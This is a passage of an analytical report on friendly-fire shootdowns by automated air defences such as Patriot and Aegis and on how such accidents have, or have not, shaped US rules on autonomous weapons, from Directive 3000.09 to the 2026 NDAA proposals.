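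Bezuhla's claim was an allegation by a politician who had often criticised the military, rather than the finding of an inquiry. It seems plausible because a fighter hunting cruise missiles has to fly close to them, where ground batteries are also firing, and a battery may have only seconds to tell the jet from a missile. But pilot error, a mechanical fault or debris from an exploding missile could also bring down a jet in those conditions.

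If a Patriot was responsible, the right response would depend on whether the crew approved the shot. A mistaken approval would resemble the Tornado case and call for better identification, while an automatic launch would be a direct argument for returning the decision to the crew. Oleshchuk's dismissal does not show which happened. Replacing a commander is a form of accountability, but it does not by itself change what the crew or the computer is authorized to do.

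Ukraine's chain of command also makes the American remedy harder to copy. In 2003 the US Air Force could take engagement authority away from Patriot crews because they belonged to a different service, the Army. Ukraine's air force runs both the fighters and the Patriots, so the service that knows where the friendly jets are already controls the batteries. Any remedy there would have to improve the links between the air force's own units.

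### Pilots who fire at the wrong aircraft

The friendly fire of 2026 has mostly involved aircrew. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a war against Iran, and early in the war the US Air Force lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait, an ally. Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, lists all three as destroyed by friendly fire.

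Accounts differ on who fired. Frank, in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, blames Kuwaiti "air defenses", while other press reports have pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The two accounts may be compatible, since a fighter on patrol is part of a country's air defences, but most readers will take the phrase to mean a missile battery. A battery might have been in automatic mode, whereas a fighter pilot chooses when to fire and at what, so if the reports about the F/A-18 are right, the loss is not evidence about automatic fire.

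Some commentators, including New Lines Magazine, still treated the shootdown as a sign of the danger of AI systems. The magazine asked whether the fault lay with the jets' IFF or with the crew or software that should have recognised it. The question about IFF is a good one whoever fired, but if a human pilot fired by mistake, the shootdown is a poor example of a weapon choosing its own targets.

A single wrong identification could explain the loss of all three jets, because a pilot who has decided that a formation is hostile may fire at every aircraft in it. If that happened, a rule requiring confirmation from a ground controller before the first shot might have saved all three, but it would also give a real attacker more time.

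Friendly fire remains a modest part of the war's losses. The Congressional Research Service counted 81 American aircraft destroyed or damaged by 5 October (Bickerton, 2026, *US F-16 crashes near Iran*). The three F-15Es make up about 4% of that count. Their share of the crewed aircraft must be higher, because the count includes many drones.

On 4 December the US Air Force lost an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected off the coast of Oman and was picked up by an uncrewed boat. Iranian media first credited Iran's air defences, while Iran's military suggested that the Americans had hit their own aircraft. On 6 December US Central Command gave its first public explanation, saying that a preliminary assessment had attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*).

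The command said this had happened after Iranian forces launched drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces. It did not identify the second aircraft or explain the mistake. The New York Times had reported that investigators' leading theory was a shot by another F-16, according to *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026). But it is unclear whether anything hit the jet, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). A pilot who believed a missile was coming might eject before impact, as the first crew did over the Red Sea.

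The full investigation is still under way, and two days is too soon to expect a restriction. In 2003, commanders took up to ten days after the Tornado was shot down to put Patriot launchers on standby. If commanders impose a restriction this time, it will probably concern how pilots identify a target before they fire. That would be good evidence that armed forces tighten their rules during a war, but it would not show that they were taking decisions back from machines.

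### "Incorrect targeting"

The Pentagon's one immediate change was to its terminology. On the day of the preliminary finding, its chief spokesperson, Sean Parnell, announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for attacks by friendly units on US or allied forces. Parnell argued that there is nothing friendly about such attacks and that troops deserve the most accurate terminology. The president had already approved the new rule, according to Kommersant's *Пентагон перестанет использовать термин «дружественный огонь»* (2026).

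Parnell has a point about the word "friendly", which many soldiers and bereaved families have found grotesque. But "incorrect targeting" is a less accurate description than "friendly fire", because it also covers firing at a school or an empty field and doesn't indicate that the victims were on the same side. It also fits some of these accidents better than others. Gettysburg's captain did choose the wrong targets, but in April 2003, if Hawley is right, the Patriot crews aimed at a false track and the interceptor then found a real aircraft by itself.

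The change could make later accidents harder to count, because researchers will have to search for two terms and then work out which cases of incorrect targeting involved friendly forces. It does not affect who may fire, at what, or with whose approval.

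## Have the accidents shaped the rules on autonomous weapons?

The main American rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Several of its requirements address faults that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but it exempts weapons like Patriot from its strictest check. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023.

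The directive is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", which the Department of Defense defines as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Both shootdowns fit this definition, since the crews meant to hit missiles. The list of possible causes in the 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, is broad enough to cover most of what went wrong with the Tornado.

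The 2023 text matches some of the problems of 2003 quite closely:

| What went wrong in 2003 | What the directive requires | Does this cover Patriot's class? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer ordered launchers to get ready, and they fired | Controls that show which actions the operator takes and which the system will take | Yes |
| The Army took a system designed for heavy missile attacks into a sky full of friendly aircraft | Monitoring for changes in the surroundings that call for new tests | Yes |
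| Crews did not know the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile | Training in the limits of the system's autonomy | Yes |
| Very broad criteria let the computer label a Tornado a missile | A check that the logic for selecting targets accounts for risks to non-targets | No, this is part of the senior review |
| IFF failed, and the battery had no wide view of the airspace | Nothing specific | – |

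The overlap may be partly coincidence, because clear controls and realistic training are standard advice for any dangerous machine. The directive names no accident and does not mention friendly fire.

Public remarks by the directive's drafters don't settle whether the accidents shaped it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, attributed its timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense. The same article mentions Patriot's errors of 2003, but the journalist drew that comparison. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the 2012 version, later discussed the shootdowns in *Army of None*, which shows that he was interested in them but doesn't establish where any clause came from. The first drafters probably had the shootdowns in mind, among other things, but nobody has shown that they led to a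 particular rule.

The directive also leaves out the most specific recommendation to come from the 2003 accidents, the Defense Science Board's advice that Patriot move towards having a person in the loop. The directive's definition of failure guards against too much caution by specifying that minimising failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Hawley objected to the Air Force's restriction on Patriot for much the same reason.

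### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central phrase applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but has no formal definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the omission was deliberate because the right level of human judgment depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

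*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who interprets judgment here as broader human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, rather than control of each shot. A person might assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which could then operate on its own. A commander who studied the airspace and then set Patriot to fire automatically at ballistic missiles could therefore meet the standard.

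Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how to get one approved. Yet in June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

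The directive is vague for a good reason, since a level of control that works when there are few threats could be fatal in a saturation attack. But the vagueness makes breaches harder to prove. After an accident, an investigator can establish whether a crew broke a rule that a person must approve every shot, but would struggle to establish that the crew's level of judgment was inappropriate. So an accident can happen without anyone having breached the directive, and then there is less pressure to change it.

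### How much testing would be enough?

Weapons exempt from the senior review must still undergo realistic testing against opponents who adapt. After the first operational test, engineers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. The aim is "sufficient confidence" that the system will work as expected, but the directive sets no numerical threshold.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to meet a numerical limit on wrongful shootdowns. If the rate is p per friendly flight, the chance of seeing none in n flights is about e^(−np). A test with no mistakes gives 95% confidence that the rate is below p only if that chance is at most 5%, so n must be at least 3 ÷ p.

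- To show a rate below one in 20,500, Patriot's rate in 2003, a test needs about 61,500 friendly flights without a mistake.
- To show a rate below one in 450,000, which would have kept wrongful shots to about 1% of Patriot's engagements in that war, it needs about 1.35 million.

No live test could include nearly that many flights. Simulations can, but they contain only the kinds of confusion that someone thought to include.

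Live tests are much better at showing what kind of mistake a system makes than how often it makes it. The Army's tests before 2003 showed what kind of mistake Patriot made, but the warning never reached the crews. The directive now requires the services to certify that they have trained operators in what a system can do. That requirement might have given the Army's evaluator more leverage over Patriot training in 2006.

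### The review that Patriot does not need

The directive's strictest check is the senior review, which happens twice:

1. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and of research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design. They check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its operators intend, and will otherwise stop or ask for further instructions.
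2. Before the weapon enters service, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. The three officials now look for evidence from tests and training, including proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

A weapon that is only semi-autonomous does not need the review, but adding an autonomous mode normally means that it does, even if crews seldom use that mode. An American equivalent of Britain's Brimstone missile might therefore need approval for the mode in which it finds its own target.

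Defences like Patriot and Aegis have had their own exemption from review by the three officials since 2012. It covers weapons that select and engage "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people, to stop time-critical or saturation attacks on bases and on vehicles or ships with people aboard. An operator must supervise the weapons, and the department must record that they qualify.

The exemption makes sense because these weapons have to act quickly, and they had been in service for decades when Carter signed the directive. But the class of weapon with the best-documented record of killing friendly aircrew is therefore exempt from the review. The exemption also depends on effective supervision. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Patriot meets that definition on paper, but in April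 2003 the tactical director had less than ten seconds to stop the engagement.

The review may never have blocked a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Early in 2023, when campaigners asked about its use, the department said it could not comment on specific weapons.

### What changed in 2023

Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, mainly because it added principles for artificial intelligence, a flow chart and a working group to help officials through the reviews. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the additions made approval easier, since project managers could now see what they had to do.

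The revision did widen the exemptions. Scharre pointed out that supervised defences now qualify even if the weapon is part of a network and located away from the base it protects. Breaking Defense infers that such a weapon could keep firing after its distant supervisor had lost contact with it. That inference may go too far, because an operator who has lost contact can't stop an engagement, and the directive still requires every weapon to keep to its operators' intentions or stop. However, the directive doesn't plainly state that a supervised defence must cease fire when its link fails. The battery that shot down the Tornado had almost no link to its headquarters, but its own crew was in the cabin.

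A second new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the field. Its wording is looser than that of the exemption for Patriot's class:

| | Defending people | Defending uncrewed vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| An operator must supervise | Yes | Yes |
| Only equipment may be the target | Yes | Yes |
| Only local defence | Yes | Not stated |
| Only against time-critical or saturation attacks | Yes | Not stated |

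This is oddly backwards, because the case for letting a computer fire is stronger when a crew is under missile attack. Waiting could kill the crew, but if a robot waits too long, only equipment is lost.

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone over enemy territory could count as "defending" it. Kallenborn also noted that enemy tanks usually have people inside. So do aircraft, and it is unclear how far the limit to equipment would protect a pilot. No accident prompted either exemption, and neither reflects the lessons of 2003.

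### The update of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the paragraph on the directive calls for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It also requires the update to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on adopting artificial intelligence, which includes eliminating "unnecessary barriers". Critics often describe the update's purpose as removing barriers to rapid deployment, but the memorandum's text is less direct.

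The same policy requires systems to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. An automatic mode with a supervising crew could meet that definition, and the memorandum does not require a person to approve each target.

The Pentagon must now review the directive every year instead of every ten years. Annual reviews could bring lessons from an accident into the rules much sooner, but they also give each year's leadership a chance to loosen the rules.

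A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews risked friendly fire, and his first question was how the new version would protect American troops from it. He also warned that an enemy could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident, because allies might then close their bases and airspace to American forces. Gallego cited no past accident, although Kuwaiti forces had reportedly shot down three American F-15Es a few months earlier.

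Horowitz was less worried about the update and told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to put reliability first. Commanders have good reason to want weapons that spare their own side, but the Army had the same reason after 2003 and still went ahead with new Patriot software even though crews in the test kept making the old mistakes.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Three months after the deadline, the latest publicly known version is still the one from January 2023. The Pentagon could have put a new version into force without publishing it, and the memorandum also provided for a classified annex. Congress should know, because a law passed for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

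### What Congress wants to know about failures

Congress has mostly tried to monitor the directive. Basumallik and colleagues describe two further duties. The Pentagon must report annually until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Since the law for fiscal year 2026, it must also give written notice within 30 days whenever it waives the senior review for an urgent military need. A supervised air defence system needs neither a review nor a waiver, so the notices would not cover a new automatic mode on Patriot.

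The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026 with its draft of the annual defence bill. It would write the senior review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and would also require:

- ways for an operator to intervene or end an engagement, and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic a system used to select its targets
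- a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Of the proposals, the repository best fits the history of these accidents. It could have provided a count of Patriot's close calls after 1991, which were reported as anecdotes, and of the false tracks that batteries did not share in 2003. Records of targeting data would also help investigators, as the data tapes from Vincennes did.

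The repository's coverage will depend on what counts as a system failure. The IFF faults on Gettysburg would clearly qualify, but the captain decided to fire. If the repository leaves out shots that a person approved, it will miss a large share of the friendly fire in which automation played a part.

Accidents do not seem to have prompted the bill. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) suggests that the cause was a dispute in February and March between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The bill is not a rejection of such weapons either, as the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

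On the evidence so far, the repository and the other safeguards are still only proposals, as no agreed final text of the bill has come to light. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, and supporters tried again on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House has its own version, and its section headings include standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

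### Who would do the testing?

The Senate committee would make the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office already approves test plans for major weapons and judges whether the tests were rigorous enough. The department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The office would then probably have to rely more on results from the programmes it is meant to check.

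The bill may also give testing work to a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that the bill would create the command, but the Senate Armed Services Committee describes its own bill as "permitting" it. PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an unofficial summary, states that the command's chief would be the main authority for operational tests of these systems. If so, the officer responsible for getting autonomous weapons into use would also run the tests that might delay them.

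Without waiting for the bill, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to speed up the use of drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets 7 January as the date for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary law (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission in the memo is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and the published wording does not mention preventing accidents.

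### Recording the "risk of inaction"

The clearest move away from the 2003 restrictions is in defences against small drones. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates these defences. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the reason, which is that protection "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions".

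The memo covers buying, fielding and permission to use these weapons, so it does not switch any of them to automatic. It keeps legal reviews, which now go through the task force's legal adviser. But a refusal under the new memo leaves a record that superiors may later hold against the person who made it, whereas in April 2003 the Air Force could simply refuse a Patriot crew's request to fire. Vincent's account mentions no matching record for approvals that turn out badly. The Senate's repository could provide one if it becomes law.

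Other guidance moves authority down the chain of command. According to ExecutiveGov, it lets the heads of the services decide which sites to protect, or delegate that choice to their service chiefs, and requires base commanders to write local procedures within 60 days. The urgency is understandable, because drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and a slow approval process is useless against them. Many of the resulting weapons will probably fall under the exemption for defending bases with people on them, so the senior officials would not have to review any automatic mode those weapons have.

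### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013. *New Agenda for Peace*, a UN policy paper, set the goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but governments have not met it. Just Security attributes the failure partly to disagreement over how to define such weapons.

Just Security describes an incident from a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, which covered the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. The incident was not friendly fire. Some analysts concluded that the drone chose its own targets, which the manufacturer disputes. If they were right, it did roughly what the people who launched it wanted, and the question is whether a machine should make that choice at all. The Patriot shootdowns involved a different problem, in which machines misidentified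 aircraft and crews trusted them. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would probably not affect Patriot, because a crew supervises it.

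## Why do some restrictions last and others fade?

The Pentagon's written rules leave most supervised air defences alone, so the response to an accident depends largely on the armed force involved. In March and April 2003, US commanders imposed two restrictions on Patriot. One lasted at most ten days, while the other was still broadly in place nearly 14 years later. Accident researchers offer several explanations for such differences. One of the best known comes from a shootdown in which people, not a computer, chose the target.

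### The Black Hawks of 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, including American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Iraq's Kurds. An AWACS radar aircraft was controlling the flights, and its crew knew the helicopters were in the area. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by congressional auditors, cites an Air Force official who counted more than 130 separate mistakes.

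The rules for the zone were meant to slow things down. Fighters had to sweep it before other allied aircraft entered, and pilots had to report anything unusual to a commander aboard the AWACS, who could stop an attack. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, describe how far practice had moved from those rules:

- The helicopters flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they had an official exception to the rule about the sweep. Nobody told the fighter pilots.
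- The helicopters stayed on a different radio frequency because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighters' orders listed the aircraft for which pilots should switch to ordinary radio, but the list omitted the Black Hawk.
- Briefings had reduced the rules of engagement to a simpler version, and some pilots did not know the details.

The lead pilot sent several IFF queries, one of which briefly produced a friendly reply. Each pilot then made a single pass to look at the helicopters, and the lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. Neither pilot reported to the commander on the AWACS.

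About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that commander's order to stop intercepting an Iraqi aircraft. The director of air operations responded by reminding pilots that they had to report. That restriction might have saved the helicopters, but it held for only about a week after the reminder.

### Rules that slide when nothing goes wrong

Scott Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, attributes the shootdown to "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Safety rules are written for the worst case, and following them on ordinary days takes extra time, so each group settles into a version that suits its own work. This does no harm until groups that rarely depend on one another suddenly have to, and each assumes that the others are still following the written rules. After an accident, commanders write stricter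 rules, and the drift can start again.

If Snook is right, restrictions wear away in quiet periods, whereas the more common expectation is that armed forces drop them when they are attacked. The task force over northern Iraq had flown for more than 1,000 days without a major accident. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter crews had complained that fighters were locking their radars on them too often and that they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighter pilots. The crews got new radios only after the shootdown killed 26 people.

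Something similar happened to Patriot crews between the two wars with Iraq. According to an Army briefing reported by Government Executive in 2003, the officers who control Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied, apparently without anyone deciding that crews no longer needed them.

Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) compared the Gettysburg shootdown with Snook's case three days after it happened, long before the Navy published any findings. The comparison was partly right, because Gettysburg's crew had put up with a poor data link for weeks, which looks like drift. But the watch did not know that IFF had failed, so they could not have gotten used to that fault.

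### Safeguards that fail together

The sociologist Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, puts less weight on habits and more on two properties of a system's design, complexity and tight coupling. The parts of a complex system affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and a failure in a tightly coupled system spreads before anyone can stop it. When a system has both properties, small failures will sometimes combine and defeat the safeguards that would have contained each one separately.

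Perrow calls such accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, not because they are frequent. In a passage quoted in How We Learn Reading Room (2022), he points out that it is normal for people to die, though each of us does it only once. A long run without accidents is therefore compatible with the theory, which makes it hard to refute.

Perrow also warns that new safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. The order that put Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 is a partial example, because it failed in a way nobody had foreseen but probably did not cause the second shootdown.

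Perrow's theory explains why accidents recur better than it explains how long restrictions last, but it does suggest which restrictions will be easy to keep. Perrow thought air traffic control had become less complex and less tightly coupled over time, so redesign can sometimes solve the problem. A Patriot crew can often wait before firing at an aircraft, and a rule that makes it wait loosens the coupling. A ballistic missile's speed limits how long the crew can wait, whatever the rule. Limits on firing at aircraft should therefore last longer than limits on firing at missiles. This fits practice on Aegis ships, where crews reserve the fully automatic mode for anti-ship missiles.

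### Inquiries with something to protect

In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Sagan searched American archives for near-catastrophes with nuclear weapons and bombers. No organisation has stronger reasons to avoid an accident than a nuclear force, yet Sagan found a disturbing number of close calls and concluded that even nuclear forces learn poorly. Leaders protect reputations and budgets, junior staff have reasons to hide mistakes, and secrecy stops lessons from spreading.

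The Black Hawk inquiry partly fits this pattern. The Secretary of Defense replaced a safety investigation, which promises witnesses confidentiality, with an accident investigation that could release more to the public. The families learned more as a result. But the pilots were also under investigation for negligent homicide. Leveson and colleagues think this probably influenced what the pilots said.

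GAO found three faults in the board's work:

- The report did not discuss the pilots' duty to contact the commander on the AWACS.
- It repeated a senior officer's incorrect statement that this commander had no authority to stop the attack.
- The board's president blamed the missing IFF reply on a wrong code in the helicopters, although some of the fighters' queries should have worked whatever the code.

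All three errors made the surviving Air Force officers look somewhat better. An Air Force task force then concluded that the shootdown did not indicate a larger problem in the service.

Yet the board also faulted people higher up, beginning its chain of causes with the task force's failure to give clear guidance. GAO found no evidence that anyone had improperly influenced the board, although the Pentagon would not let it interview the officers who handled the later disciplinary cases. Of the 14 officers investigated, one was acquitted at a court-martial, ten received reprimands or milder letters, and three faced no action. Around the time of a congressional hearing in August 1995, the Air Force's chief of staff went further and barred both pilots from flying duties for three years. Outside scrutiny seems to have made the service stricter with its own people, as Sagan would expect.

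If Sagan is right, the changes that last will be those that require the institution to give up little. The Army air defence school's list of twelve problems after the 2003 invasion is consistent with this, because it did not include Patriot's automatic mode.

### A standard that keeps moving

Bode and Watts look at decades of automated air defence instead of single accidents. They accept that failures have led to "some tactical changes in operating practices", but find no broader rethinking of whether to keep automating. As armed forces go on using these systems, a smaller role for the operator starts to seem normal, although no government has announced it as policy. An individual restriction could therefore last for many years while the general standard of human control continued to fall.

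One American law may well have lasted because it restricts so little. Since 1987, it has reportedly allowed missile defences such as Patriot to use lethal force only "by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has defined such a decision, and Patriot crews used automatic mode in two wars while the law was in force.

Their argument is hard to test because they describe the new standard as implicit, so few documents could confirm or contradict it. Their catalogue of 28 systems is better evidence of what the machines can do than of the settings that crews choose. They mention the strongest counterexample, the Air Force's control over Patriot shots, only in a footnote. They could fairly reply that this rule moved a decision from one group of people to another without changing the computer's role.

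### The case that armed forces learn

Bode and Watts also concede that "Militaries want to enhance control", which is where the optimistic case starts. Friendly fire kills trained crews, destroys expensive aircraft, and frightens the pilots who have to fly near the weapon responsible. The victims' comrades serve in the same force and can complain to the same commanders. Researchers on high-reliability organisations also expect well-run institutions to learn from accidents and near misses, according to Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019).

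The days after the Black Hawk shootdown provide the best evidence. Commanders began making changes within 24 hours:

- They restricted the procedures for engaging Iraqi helicopters.
- They added the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily orders that listed other aircraft.
- They required someone to confirm aloud that each aircraft's IFF worked before it entered the zone.
- They had crews install radios that could reach the fighters and paint white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades.

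Three later reviews produced about 350 recommendations. By mid-October 1994 the Air Force had recertified every AWACS crew. It also planned to limit the crews' temporary postings to 120 days a year, and in the first half of 1995 the figure fell from 166 days to 135.

The Army showed some of the same willingness in 2004, when the general in charge of its air defence centre asked for Hawley's study because of what the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls an "unacceptable" fratricide rate.

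A long list of recommendations is weak evidence of learning. A second team made 166 of the Black Hawk recommendations in October 1995, 18 months after the shootdown, which could mean either that the reviewers were thorough or that much was still wrong. GAO did not assess whether the corrections were appropriate. This was also an easy case, because the Air Force lost almost nothing by waiting longer before firing at a slow helicopter. Officials agreed that the helicopters had posed no threat to the fighters and that the pilots had no reason to hurry.

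### Eight accidents compared

| Failure | Restriction | Imposed by | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes shoots down an airliner, 1988 | None known | – | – | – |
| Patriots fire at phantom missiles, 1991 | No automatic fire | US units | Unknown | Unknown, perhaps repairs |
| F-15s shoot down Black Hawks, 1994 | Tighter rules for firing at helicopters | European Command and the task force | Unknown | Unknown |
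| Yugiri shoots down an A-6, 1996 | No live ammunition | American and Japanese officials | Set to last until the inquiry finished | Presumably the inquiry's findings |
| Patriot shoots down a Tornado, 2003 | Launchers on standby | US commanders | At most ten days | A second shootdown and a stricter rule |
| Patriots shoot down an F/A-18, 2003 | No shot without Air Force approval | US Air Force | At least until 2017, in similar form | No known end |
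| Anti-aircraft gun kills nine at Lohatla, 2007 | No firing of 35mm guns | South African army | Set to last until the army knew the cause | Presumably the inquiry's findings |
| Gettysburg shoots down an F/A-18, 2024 | None disclosed | – | – | – |

The table leaves out Stark and Hanit, whose defences did not fire, and precautions such as the redesign of Brimstone. It also leaves out accidents with no public account of the response, such as the damage to the battleship Missouri.

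Six of the eight accidents led to a restriction, so the optimists are right that armed forces usually react. Only the changes to Patriot in 1991 and after the Tornado's loss limited what a computer could do without a person. The other restrictions limited people or stopped the weapon from firing altogether. Only the Air Force's rule is known to have lasted long after the emergency that produced it.

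### Who bears the cost?

Only the Air Force could lift the restriction it had imposed, and it had little reason to do so. The rule made its pilots safer, while the extra danger from a late shot fell mostly on Army crews and the troops they were protecting.

In 1991 the units delayed by a human check also benefited from it. They were using up interceptors on phantom targets, so the check saved ammunition as well as protecting aircraft. Once engineers had repaired the radars and software, the check still caused delay but helped those units much less.

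Self-interest probably best explains why one of the two restrictions of 2003 outlasted the other, though this explanation relies heavily on a single long-lasting rule. The Iranian attack on Al Udeid air base in June 2025 offers a good test, because late approval to fire Patriot would have endangered the Air Force's own people. It would strongly support the explanation if the Air Force gave crews there more freedom to fire than it gave batteries guarding Army units. Public accounts do not reveal who had to approve the shots.

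The rule fits poorly with research on high-reliability organisations. According to Understanding Society, one recommendation from this research is to decentralise authority so that the people closest to a danger can respond quickly. The longest-lasting restriction in the table centralised authority instead.

Who the victims are probably matters too. Nobody restricted American captains after the Vincennes killed 290 people on an Iranian airliner, but the loss of one American aircraft in 1996 stopped live firing even though both aviators survived. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the victims' families had enough influence in Washington to help bring about a congressional hearing. The Patriot cases are less clear. The deaths of two British airmen led to the standby order, and the death of an American Navy pilot led to the much stricter Air Force rule. American lives may have counted for more,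 but two accidents in eleven days would have alarmed any air force more than a single accident.

### Quiet years and constant threats

A restriction is easier to keep when the enemy seldom attacks, because it then seldom hinders defense. Between 2003 and 2017, American Patriot crews rarely had to fire, so the Air Force's rule rarely delayed an urgent shot.

The Patriot rule may have survived such a long quiet period because crews rarely had to use it, although Snook's account might suggest that it would have eroded. Helicopters flew into northern Iraq regularly, and each flight gave crews and planners a reason to simplify the procedure. A Patriot crew that never fires doesn't go through a firing procedure, so it has no reason to shorten one. Such a rule can survive on paper for years without anyone finding out whether it works under attack.

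A rule that requires approval from above depends on a working communications link. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops, an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people aboard. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts describe, the operator tried to get approval but could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic, had about ten seconds to decide, and fired. Iranian officials had an interest in blaming one person, so the details may be wrong.

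The table offers some support for the idea that threat matters. Restrictions followed all three accidents that happened in training or with little enemy threat (the Black Hawks, Yugiri and Lohatla), but only three of the five that happened in combat. However, this pattern could easily be chance. If threat made no difference, three accidents picked at random from these eight would all have led to restrictions 36% of the time (6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6).

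### Orders, training and equipment

Leveson and colleagues offer a more practical way to predict which measures will last. In their model, accidents happen when an organisation stops enforcing its safety limits as people adapt to other goals, so each level of command needs to know what the level below is actually doing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) recommend this kind of systems approach in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* because they consider high-reliability research of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

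With some orders, commanders learn automatically whether crews are complying. A Patriot crew that needs Air Force approval has to ask every time, so the Air Force learns of every intended shot unless the crew openly disobeys. The F-15 pilots' duty to report, by contrast, depended on them choosing to call. Their superiors could repeat the order but had no routine way to tell whether pilots were following it until something went wrong.

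Training is easier to neglect. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall, who wrote in 1993 that flying missions in support of UN peacekeeping had not needed special training because "Pre-mission briefings are sufficient." The rules over northern Iraq became simplified in such briefings. Even good training is lost when the people who received it move on, a particular problem for Patriot because of the early reassignments that Hawley criticised.

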